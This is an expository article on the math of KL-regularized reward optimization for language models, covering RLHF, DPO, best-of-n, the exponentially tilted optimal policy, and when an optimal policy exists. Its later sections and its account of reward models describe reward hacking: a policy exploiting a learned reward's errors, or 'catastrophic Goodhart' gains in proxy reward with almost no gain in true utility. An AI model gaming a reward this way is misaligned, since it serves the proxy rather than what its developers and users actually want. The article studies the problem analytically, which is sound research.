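# When optimal policies for reward-plus-regularization objectives exist and what they predict

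## The objective, the methods and the inference to be tested

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large body of writing. They often train it again to produce responses that earn a high score, called the reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model it was before. The reward and this penalty, called a regularizer, together form a reward-plus-regularization objective. For the most common penalty, the best possible model is exactly the old model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This formula doesn't include the training algorithm, so researchers often use it directly to infer how trained models behave. That inference rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail independently.

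### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it generates. The model generates a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. A policy, written π, gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Here the policy is a language model, but the term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of from examples to copy. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before reward training. The reward r(y) is a number that rates a response y. The policy, the reference model and the reward also depend on the prompt, but the formulas are simpler when written for one prompt, even though training averages over many.

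The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p it is the average, under q, of the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a question half the time and the trained policy answers "yes" nine times in ten. Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is infinite if π gives positive probability to any response that has zero probability under π_ref. A policy with finite KL divergence from the reference model therefore stays within the reference model's support,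 the set of responses to which π_ref gives positive probability.

The objective is the average reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The positive number β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, and a small β lets reward dominate.

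A toy case with three responses shows the trade-off between reward and regularization. The reference model gives a bland answer, A, with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.25, and the best answer, C, with probability 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Here are three candidate policies, with J computed at two values of β.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
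|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (reference) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.241 | 0.559 | 0.776 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 2.00 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 1.700 |

Always giving the best answer scores worse than leaving the reference model unchanged when β = 1, but it is the best of the three by a wide margin when β = 0.1.

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) therefore rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. On this scale, they fixed β at 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts.

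### RLHF, DPO and best-of-n

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labelers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. They then broke each ranking into pairs, so that nine responses yield 36 comparisons. To these pairs they fitted a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number in place of next-token probabilities. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

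P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) )

How often labelers prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the toy rewards came from such a model, labelers would choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time, and adding a constant to all three rewards would not change these percentages. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and generates responses. The reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term equals the KL penalty. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with a high net score more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in current practice,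 training usually gives the reward once, at the end of the response, but applies the penalty to every token.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is still accurate. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Accuracy is a concern because the reward model is a learned proxy for what people want, and a policy can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes. Training for reasoning tasks often needs no reward model, because a program can mark each answer right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the dominant algorithm for such training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), optimizes the same KL-penalized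 objective, though some recent projects drop the penalty as too conservative.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe sampling pairs of responses from the reference model, having people label the better one, and then adjusting the policy by ordinary supervised training. This training raises the probability of the preferred response against the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model, and makes the strongest adjustments on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. The policy generates nothing during training, which saves a great deal of computation. β remains as a setting in the loss function. In practice, developers like to reuse public preference data, whose responses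 may come from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute reference model by training on the preferred responses. They present DPO as implicitly optimizing the same objective as RLHF.

Best-of-n involves no training. The developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all and delivers the one with the highest reward. In the toy case with n = 4, the user gets C whenever at least one of the four draws is C, which happens about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The procedure as a whole still gives each response a probability, so it too is a policy. The extra computation comes when the model is used, because it must generate n responses for each one delivered.

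### Where the objective came from

The objective predates its use on language models and comes from control theory, the study of how best to steer a system. In 2005, Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* considered systems subject to random noise, with a penalty that grows as the square of the steering force. When the penalty and the noise are in a certain proportion, the normally intractable equation for the best control becomes linear, and the noise level acts like a temperature. Kappen's penalty did not include a KL divergence, but Todorov introduced one a year later in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. Todorov took a system that moves between states with given probabilities, let the controller change those probabilities freely, and set the penalty equal to the KL divergence between the changed probabilities and the original ones. With that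 penalty, the best control has a closed form. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named this family "KL control problems" and showed that it includes Kappen's earlier problem as a special case.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They replaced the uncontrolled system with a network trained on existing melodies, then rewarded a second network for obeying rules of music theory and penalized it for moving away from the first. (They divide the reward by a constant c and leave the KL term unweighted, so multiplying their objective by c gives J with β = c.) Ziegler and colleagues, who say they follow this work, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks, two of style and two of summarization. Ouyang and colleagues then scaled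 the method up to GPT-3, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

How much research on language models owed to the earlier field is open to some dispute. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, concludes that it largely rediscovered the results on its own. That may be fair for the formula, but the objective can be traced more clearly to the earlier field, since Jaques and colleagues cite both Todorov and Kappen, and Ziegler and colleagues cite Jaques.

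### From the objective to the trained model

If trained models do end up at the policy that maximizes J, the reference model, the reward and β would be enough to predict how a model behaves after training. One could make the prediction before training, without knowing the learning rate, the order of the data or whether the developer would use PPO or DPO. Ziegler and colleagues did something close to this on a test task where they knew the reward function exactly. To estimate the reward that an optimal policy would earn, they drew many responses from the reference model and reweighted them by the exponential of r/β. Their trained policies earned less reward than this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

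Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to one fixed target distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) offers this equivalence as an explanation of why RLHF works as well as it does. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which concerns simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, includes a proof of it. The result is useful there because, if the target is known, one can in principle sample from it without changing the model's weights. In AI safety, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws on the result to liken a model after RLHF to the pretrained model updated on a piece of evidence, with the reward serving as the evidence. If that holds, much of what researchers know about pretrained models also applies after RLHF.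 But the equivalence describes training that has converged, and the same paper observes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. A run stopped that way may be far from the maximizer of J.

Written out, the inference has five premises.

1. Training optimizes the stated objective. Often it optimizes a relative of it. The default InstructGPT models also earned credit for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, a term that Ouyang and colleagues added to repair losses on standard benchmarks. Ziegler and colleagues, in some experiments, moved β up and down during training to hit a chosen KL divergence.
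2. The objective has a maximizer. Some objectives have an upper limit that no policy attains. If a response of n tokens earned a reward of 1 − 1/n, with no penalty and no cap on length, a longer response would always do better and no policy would be best.
3. It has only one. Take away the penalty and let a program mark answers right or wrong. As Dymetman points out, a policy that repeats a single correct answer forever then scores exactly as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.
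4. The model can represent it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, observe that the derivation of DPO assumes a policy class, the set of policies that an architecture can represent, with every possible distribution in it. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so their policy class is much smaller.
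5. Training reaches it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. Runs that had all reached a single maximizer would have finished at the same one.

These premises imply that the trained model behaves like the maximizer, whichever algorithm produced it. Once the reward and the regularizer are specified, the existence and uniqueness of a maximizer are questions for proof. The other premises concern particular models and training runs, and only experiments can settle most of what they claim. Best-of-n fits this scheme poorly because it has no β and does not optimize a penalized objective. If its output resembles the maximizer of J, the resemblance needs a separate explanation.

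## The optimal policy in closed form

When a prompt has finitely many possible responses, J has exactly one maximizer for any positive β, and it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Finiteness is a mild assumption for language models, because a finite vocabulary and a cap on length allow only finitely many responses. Infinite response sets need extra conditions. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses.

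### One identity

Start from the candidate solution, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The result, π*, is the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*:

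r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Now take any policy q and substitute this expression for the reward in J(q), which is the average under q of r(y) − β · log(q(y)/π_ref(y)). The two logarithms containing π_ref cancel, leaving

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*)

If q gives probability to a response outside the reference model's support, both sides equal minus infinity, so the identity holds for every q.

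Only the last term depends on q, and KL divergence is never negative. (Since log t ≤ t − 1, the sum Σ q · log(π*/q) is at most Σ q · (π*/q − 1), which is at most zero, with equality only when q = π*.) So π* is the unique maximizer, the maximum is β log Z, and any other policy q falls short of the maximum by exactly β · KL(q ‖ π*). Z and the tilt are specific to each prompt. Dymetman emphasizes that this argument needs no differentiation or convexity theory. Rafailov and colleagues use a version of it in the appendix to their DPO paper.

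In the toy case at β = 1, the unnormalized weights of A, B and C are 0.70, 0.25e = 0.680 and 0.05e² = 0.369. They sum to Z = 1.749, and dividing by Z gives the first row below.

| β | π* for A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | Maximum of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 |
| 0.5 | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.832 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003, 0.0002, 0.9998 | 2.000 | 2.993 | 1.700 |

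At β = 1, the reference model scores 0.35. It falls 0.209 below the maximum, which is equal to its KL divergence to π*. Always answering C falls 1.555 below the maximum, or −log 0.211. The middle candidate from the earlier table, (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), is almost optimal, with a shortfall below 0.0005.

The identity also implies that a policy that falls short of the maximum by δ has a KL divergence of δ/β to π*, so when β is small, a policy that scores close to the maximum may still behave very differently from π*. At β = 0.03, for example, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in the probability of any set of responses by √(KL/2), which allows a difference of up to about 0.41 in this case.

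The identity also shows how much is lost by training on the wrong reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who optimize against a cheap automated judge because expert labels are scarce. If training reaches the exact optimum for the judge's scores, the loss on the true objective is β times the KL divergence from that policy to the true optimum. Suppose the judge scores C at 3 instead of 2, with β = 1. The policy then gives C 42% of the time instead of 21%. The true average reward rises from 0.811 to 1.128, but the KL divergence from the reference model rises by more, from 0.252 to 0.680, so the true J drops by 0.112.

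Dandapanthula and colleagues bound this loss by the product of 1/(2β), the variance of the judge's error, and a coverage factor. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) The variance is taken over the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for experts to label. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any policy on the path from the judge's optimum to the true one and its probability under that labelling distribution. If the labelled outputs come from the reference model, the toy case has a variance of 0.0475 and a coverage factor of 8.4, so the bound is 0.200. The variance is small and the coverage factor is large because C is rare under the reference model.

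### The proof by Lagrange multipliers

Many papers reach the same formula by calculus. They add a multiplier λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to each q(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β · log( q(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, which must be 1/Z. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) gives this derivation for choosing actions in a general decision problem. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) attributes the formula to the method of Lagrange multipliers and cites Rafailov and colleagues, whose appendix does not use that method.

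As it stands, the calculus proves less than the identity does. A zero derivative is a necessary condition for a maximum in the interior of the set of distributions, and *Dynamic Policy Programming* calls it a necessary condition. A minimum or a saddle point would also satisfy it, and a maximum on the boundary, where some response has probability zero, need not.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) argues that J is concave because expected reward is linear in the policy and KL divergence, which J subtracts, is convex. Expected reward is linear because the expected reward of a mixture of two policies is the same mixture of their expected rewards. An interior point where the derivative of J is zero is therefore at least as good as every other point, including those on the boundary. KL divergence is strictly convex in the policy, so this maximum is unique.

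Papers usually give the nonnegativity constraint one sentence or don't mention it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits the constraint and notes that the solution satisfies it automatically, which is true because an exponential is positive. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) writes out the full conditions, with an extra multiplier for each action that must be zero wherever the action's probability is positive. With a KL penalty, these multipliers are all zero on the reference model's support, because the derivative of J contains −β · log q(y), which grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero. The optimal policy therefore gives every response in the support some probability, which is why A keeps a probability of about 3 in 100 million at β = 0.1. Some other regularizers do push probabilities to exactly zero, and for them the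 multipliers matter.

The multiplier method also works with a hard limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) preferred a limit for their control algorithm in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* because reward and KL divergence have no common scale, which makes the penalty weight hard to choose. The multiplier on the limit then serves as β. The identity implies that if KL(q ‖ π_ref) is at most ε, the expected reward of q is at most β log Z + βε for every β, and π* reaches this bound at the β where its divergence from π_ref equals ε. Abdolmaleki and colleagues find their multiplier by minimizing the same expression, averaged over states. In the toy case, no policy within 0.252 nats of the reference model can have an expected reward above 0.811.

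### What the tilt changes and what it preserves

The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp((r(y) − β log Z)/β), so a response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z, the maximum of J. This threshold rises as β falls. B has a reward of 1, which is above the threshold at β = 1 and β = 0.5 but below it at β = 0.1, where the threshold is 1.700. B's probability is 0.25 in the reference model, 0.389 at β = 1, 0.350 at β = 0.5, and almost zero at β = 0.1. A response with an above-average reward can therefore lose nearly all its probability when the penalty is weak enough.

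Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, so π* stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. This constant is the only part of the reward that cannot be inferred from Bradley–Terry comparisons.

For any two responses in the support, the odds change only through the difference in reward:

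π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

Responses with equal reward therefore keep their relative odds at every β. Suppose a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If an unusual correct proof made up a tenth of the total probability of correct answers before training, it still makes up a tenth at the optimum.

A response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. If rewards are finite, every response with positive probability under π_ref also has positive probability under π*, so the two policies have the same support. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) uses this fact in learning from a fixed dataset. If the reference policy also generated the data, the data can contain every choice that the optimal policy makes. The shared support rules out almost nothing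 for language models, because a standard model gives every token some positive probability.

A limit on amplification says more about such models. Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it is at least as large as exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward in the support. It follows that

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min)/β )

At β = 1, the toy rewards limit the increase in any response's probability to a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and C's probability increases by a factor of 4.2. The bound is most useful for rare responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a response that the reference model gives once in a billion draws has a probability below one in 45,000 under the optimal policy. The same bound applies to the total probability of any set of responses, such as all those containing a certain kind of mistake. But it grows exponentially with the reward range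 divided by β, and at β = 0.03 it is about 3 × 10¹⁴, which rules out very little.

### Token by token

The tilt reweights whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. For responses of bounded length, the optimal choice at each token follows from a recursion that starts at the end. Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, and let (s, a) be that prefix with token a added. If the reward arrives only when the response is complete, define the soft value V as

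V(s) = r(y), when s is a complete response y

V(s) = β · log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) · exp( V(s, a)/β ), otherwise

At each prefix, the choice of the next token is a small version of the original problem, with V(s, a) as the reward. The penalty splits in the same way, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The identity therefore gives the optimal next-token probabilities:

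π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (V(s, a) − V(s))/β )

*Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) shows how these choices combine. In the product of the probabilities along a response, every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The product is therefore π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − V(prompt))/β). Since V(prompt) = β log Z, this is the tilted distribution over whole responses.

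To see the recursion at work, suppose B and C begin with the same token, v, and A begins with another. The reference model chooses v with probability 0.30 and then finishes with B five times in six. At β = 1:

- The soft value after v is log( (5/6)e + (1/6)e² ) = 1.252. The plain average reward after v is 1.167, and the soft value is higher because the exponential favours the better ending.
- The soft value of the prompt is log(0.70 + 0.30 · e^1.252) = 0.559, equal to log Z.
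- The optimal probability of v is 0.30 · exp(1.252 − 0.559) = 0.600.
- After v, the optimal probability of finishing with B drops from 0.833 to 0.648, and 0.600 × 0.648 = 0.389, as in the table.

B as a whole gains probability even though its second token loses some. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret such changes as token-level credit. The log-ratio of a token's optimal and reference probabilities, multiplied by β, equals the reward at that step plus the change in soft value. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any language model is optimal in this sense for some token-level reward. The same holds for whole responses, since any policy π with the reference model's support is the tilt for the reward β · log(π/π_ref). So the exponential form by itself excludes no behaviour, and we can derive a testable prediction from it only when we know the reward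 independently of the trained model.

The cancellation works because adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same next prefix. Hao and colleagues treat the more general case, in which the environment may respond at random and the recursion must average V over the possible next states. The optimal policy still has an exponential form at each step, but the soft values no longer cancel over whole trajectories, because a policy can reweight its own choices but not the environment's responses. This applies, for example, to an agent that calls a search engine with unpredictable results.

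Computing V exactly means summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Tilting each token using only local information takes far less computation but produces a different distribution. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, examine the case where the reward is the reference model's own log-probability. The exact tilt then raises each response's probability to the power α = 1 + 1/β and normalizes. Lowering the sampling temperature instead raises each token's probability to that power, which ignores how uncertain the text after that token will be. Compared with this local method, the exact tilt favours tokens whose continuations are more predictable. In the two-token example with α = 2, v has probability 11.7% under the exact tilt and 15.5% under the local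 method. Tomihari and Sato also tested both with α = 4 on 500 competition mathematics problems, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math. Ordinary sampling solved 50.8% of the problems, token-level tilting 68.3%, and an approximate sampler for the exact tilt 71.4%.

Because the formula determines the target in advance, it can also expose mistakes in experiments. Deleu and colleagues re-examined a published test in which KL-regularized reinforcement learning seemed unable to reproduce a target made of 25 clusters of points. The earlier experimenters had used exp(−E) as the reward, where E is a score to be kept low, but the target required −E. The optimum of their objective therefore contained an exponential inside an exponential and didn't match the target. When Deleu and colleagues corrected the reward, a simple algorithm recovered the target accurately. They also changed the sampling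 procedure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### The solution as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalizes. The tilt has the same form, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and Z as the overall probability of the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues make this precise with a yes-or-no event whose probability, given response y, is exp(r(y)) at β = 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so they require rewards of zero or less. For a finite set of responses, any reward function can be made to meet this requirement by subtracting the highest reward from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged.

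In the toy case, the event then has probability 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. If we draw responses from the reference model and accept each one with its event probability, drawing again after each rejection, the accepted responses follow π* exactly, without any training. About 24% of draws are accepted at β = 1 and 10% at β = 0.5. The expected number of draws is at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β), the same cap as on amplification. This bound grows rapidly as β shrinks, and the method becomes impractical when β is small and good responses are rare.

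β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a vanishing one as treating the observation as absolute truth. More exactly, halving β squares the likelihood, which amounts to making the same observation twice. Tilting the β = 1 solution a second time by exp(r) does give the β = 0.5 row of the table. It follows that a developer who trains to the optimum, adopts the result as the new reference model and trains again with the same reward has in effect halved β.

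The analogy adds no new mathematics. Dividing the identity by β gives log Z = J(q)/β + KL(q ‖ π*), which statisticians know as the decomposition behind variational inference, a method that approximates a posterior by minimizing a divergence to it. The analogy lets Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. A bad result can come from a reward that misdescribes the preferences or from a poor approximation to the posterior, and these problems need different remedies. The separation also shows that training and decoding-time methods, such as discarding unacceptable samples, can be alternative ways to approach the same target.

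They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximizing reward alone collapses the model onto its highest-scoring responses. Generative Distributional Control performs comparably to the KL-penalized objective, even though it minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π), and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that divergence minimization accounts for the success of RLHF. The identity can't settle this, because the two descriptions of J are the same function up to a constant and a scale factor. The argument therefore depends on the experimental comparison, which involves a different divergence.

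In some cases, the optimal policy is literally a Bayesian posterior. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text y is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimal policy is exactly the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. A reward model fitted to comparisons does not give the log-probability of any such event, and setting β = 0.1 raises exp(r(y)) to the tenth power, as if a single score were ten independent observations. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

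## When an optimal policy exists

With a KL penalty, an optimal policy exists whenever the reward has an upper limit. Language models choose from finitely many responses in practice, so their reward has an upper limit and the second premise of the inference holds. Unbounded rewards still matter because a reward with an extremely high limit produces nearly the same behaviour as one with no limit.

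### Finite response sets and bounded rewards

If the response set is finite, Z is a finite sum, so the identity J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*) shows that π* is optimal. If the set is infinite but no reward exceeds r_max, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(r_max/β), and so is its average Z. Because r · exp(r/β) never falls below −β/e, the tilted distribution has a finite average reward even if the reference model's own average is minus infinity.

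The earlier reward of 1 − 1/n for a response of n tokens has no optimal policy without a penalty. With a penalty at β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, an optimal policy exists, and its most likely response length is four tokens.

Theoretical papers often assume conditions that guarantee an optimal policy exists. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, assumes that the fitted reward is bounded on the reference model's support. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which replaces the average reward with the expected best reward among k responses, makes the same assumption for each prompt. It extends its formula to unbounded rewards only under extra conditions, including that some policy attains the optimum. Other objectives need separate analysis because chi-squared and forward-KL penalties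 have different existence conditions, and the DPO loss can lack a minimizer even when the response set is finite.

### Three cases for unbounded rewards

When rewards have no upper limit, existence depends on whether high rewards become rare faster than exp(r/β) grows. To see this, take only the responses with reward at most m, reweight the reference model by exp(r/β) among them, and give all other responses zero probability. Call this policy π_m, and let Z_m be the part of Z that comes from those responses. Substituting π_m into the objective gives

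J(π_m) = β log Z_m

As m grows, Z_m approaches Z. When Z is finite, the identity also implies that no policy can score above β log Z. The supremum of J is therefore β log Z, whether Z is finite or infinite, and there are three cases.

- (a) Z and the average reward under π* are both finite. π* attains the supremum.
- (b) Z is finite, but the average reward under π* is infinite. The policies π_m come as close to β log Z as we like, and no policy reaches it.
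- (c) Z is infinite. J has no upper bound.

In case (b), π* is a proper distribution that one could in principle sample from, but its average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model are both infinite, so J(π*) is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Dymetman says a maximizer exists, requiring only that exp(r/β) have a finite average under the reference model. That condition guarantees the value β log Z but not a maximizer, because it allows case (b).

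If Z is finite at one β, then both Z and the tilted average are finite at every larger β, because an exponential in r grows faster than r. Each reward distribution therefore has a critical β, with case (a) above it and case (c) below it. Case (b) can occur only at the critical β.

### Examples

Suppose the reward of the reference model's responses has density e^(−r) for r ≥ 0. Then Z is the integral of exp(r/β − r), which converges only for β > 1 and equals β/(β − 1). The tilted reward is again exponentially distributed, and its average happens to equal Z.

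| β | Average reward under π* | KL from π_ref (nats) | Maximum of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.307 | 2 log 2 = 1.386 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.60 | 2.638 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 95.4 | 4.661 |

The optimal policy changes drastically as β approaches 1, although the maximum of J rises slowly. At β = 1, Z_m equals m, so J(π_m) = log m, which has no upper bound but still grows slowly. Reaching J = 10 requires rewards of up to about 22,000.

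A density proportional to e^(−r)/r² on r ≥ 1 is an example of case (b) at β = 1. The tilt cancels the exponential and leaves 1/r², which has a finite integral but an infinite mean. The supremum of J is 1.907.

| Highest reward allowed, m | Average reward under π_m | Shortfall from the supremum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.56 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

The last two policies have almost the same score, but one has twice the average reward of the other. Dividing by r³ instead of r² would give case (a) at β = 1, with a tilted average of 2.

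A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, e^(ct) times the probability that the reward exceeds t grows without limit as t increases. Power-law and lognormal distributions are examples. Z is at least exp(t/β) times that probability for every t, so a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β. Case (c) therefore applies however strong the penalty is.

### High reward at almost no divergence

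Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the reference. This is stronger than the absence of an upper bound. To prove it, they pick a high threshold t and scale the probabilities of rewards above t by one factor and the rest by another, so that the total probability above t rises to c/t for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

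For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so that its mean is 2, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100 responses, its mean reward is about 22, and its KL divergence is 0.082 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 responses. Its mean reward is still about 22, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

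The same calculation explains the critical β of the exponential example, where log(1/P) equals t. Each extra unit of reward requires about one more nat however high the threshold is, so raising the threshold improves the objective only if β is below 1. For a normal distribution, log(1/P) is roughly t²/2, so the number of nats required for each extra unit of reward keeps rising with the threshold.

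Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models by applying the same scaling to whole responses. The next-token probabilities of the rescaled distribution then define the policy. This works because the reward depends only on the finished text. A hard limit on KL divergence doesn't help either, since any positive limit still allows unlimited reward.

A policy can greatly raise the proxy reward while barely improving true utility. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error. A companion theorem shows that if V is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), a small KL divergence can change its mean only slightly. If V is standard normal, the change is at most √(2 · KL), so the policy above with a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise the proxy by 20 while raising utility by at most about 0.017. Kwa and colleagues call this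 outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find these low-divergence policies, which are one family among many with high scores. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case utility might grow too. In case (c), then, the objective alone does not predict behaviour, which also depends on the dynamics of training and so on the choice of algorithm.

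### Light-tailed errors and independence

A contrasting theorem shows that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. The exponential tilt exp((X + V)/β) is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), so it acts on the independent error X and utility V separately. Utility therefore follows its own tilted distribution, as if the error were absent.

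The theorem requires tails lighter than any exponential, a stronger condition than the one it states. Suppose the utility V is standard normal and the error X has density e^(−x). Both are light-tailed by the paper's definition. The optimal policy exists only for β > 1, where it gives V an average of 1/β and X an average of β/(β − 1). As β falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit while the average utility never exceeds 1.

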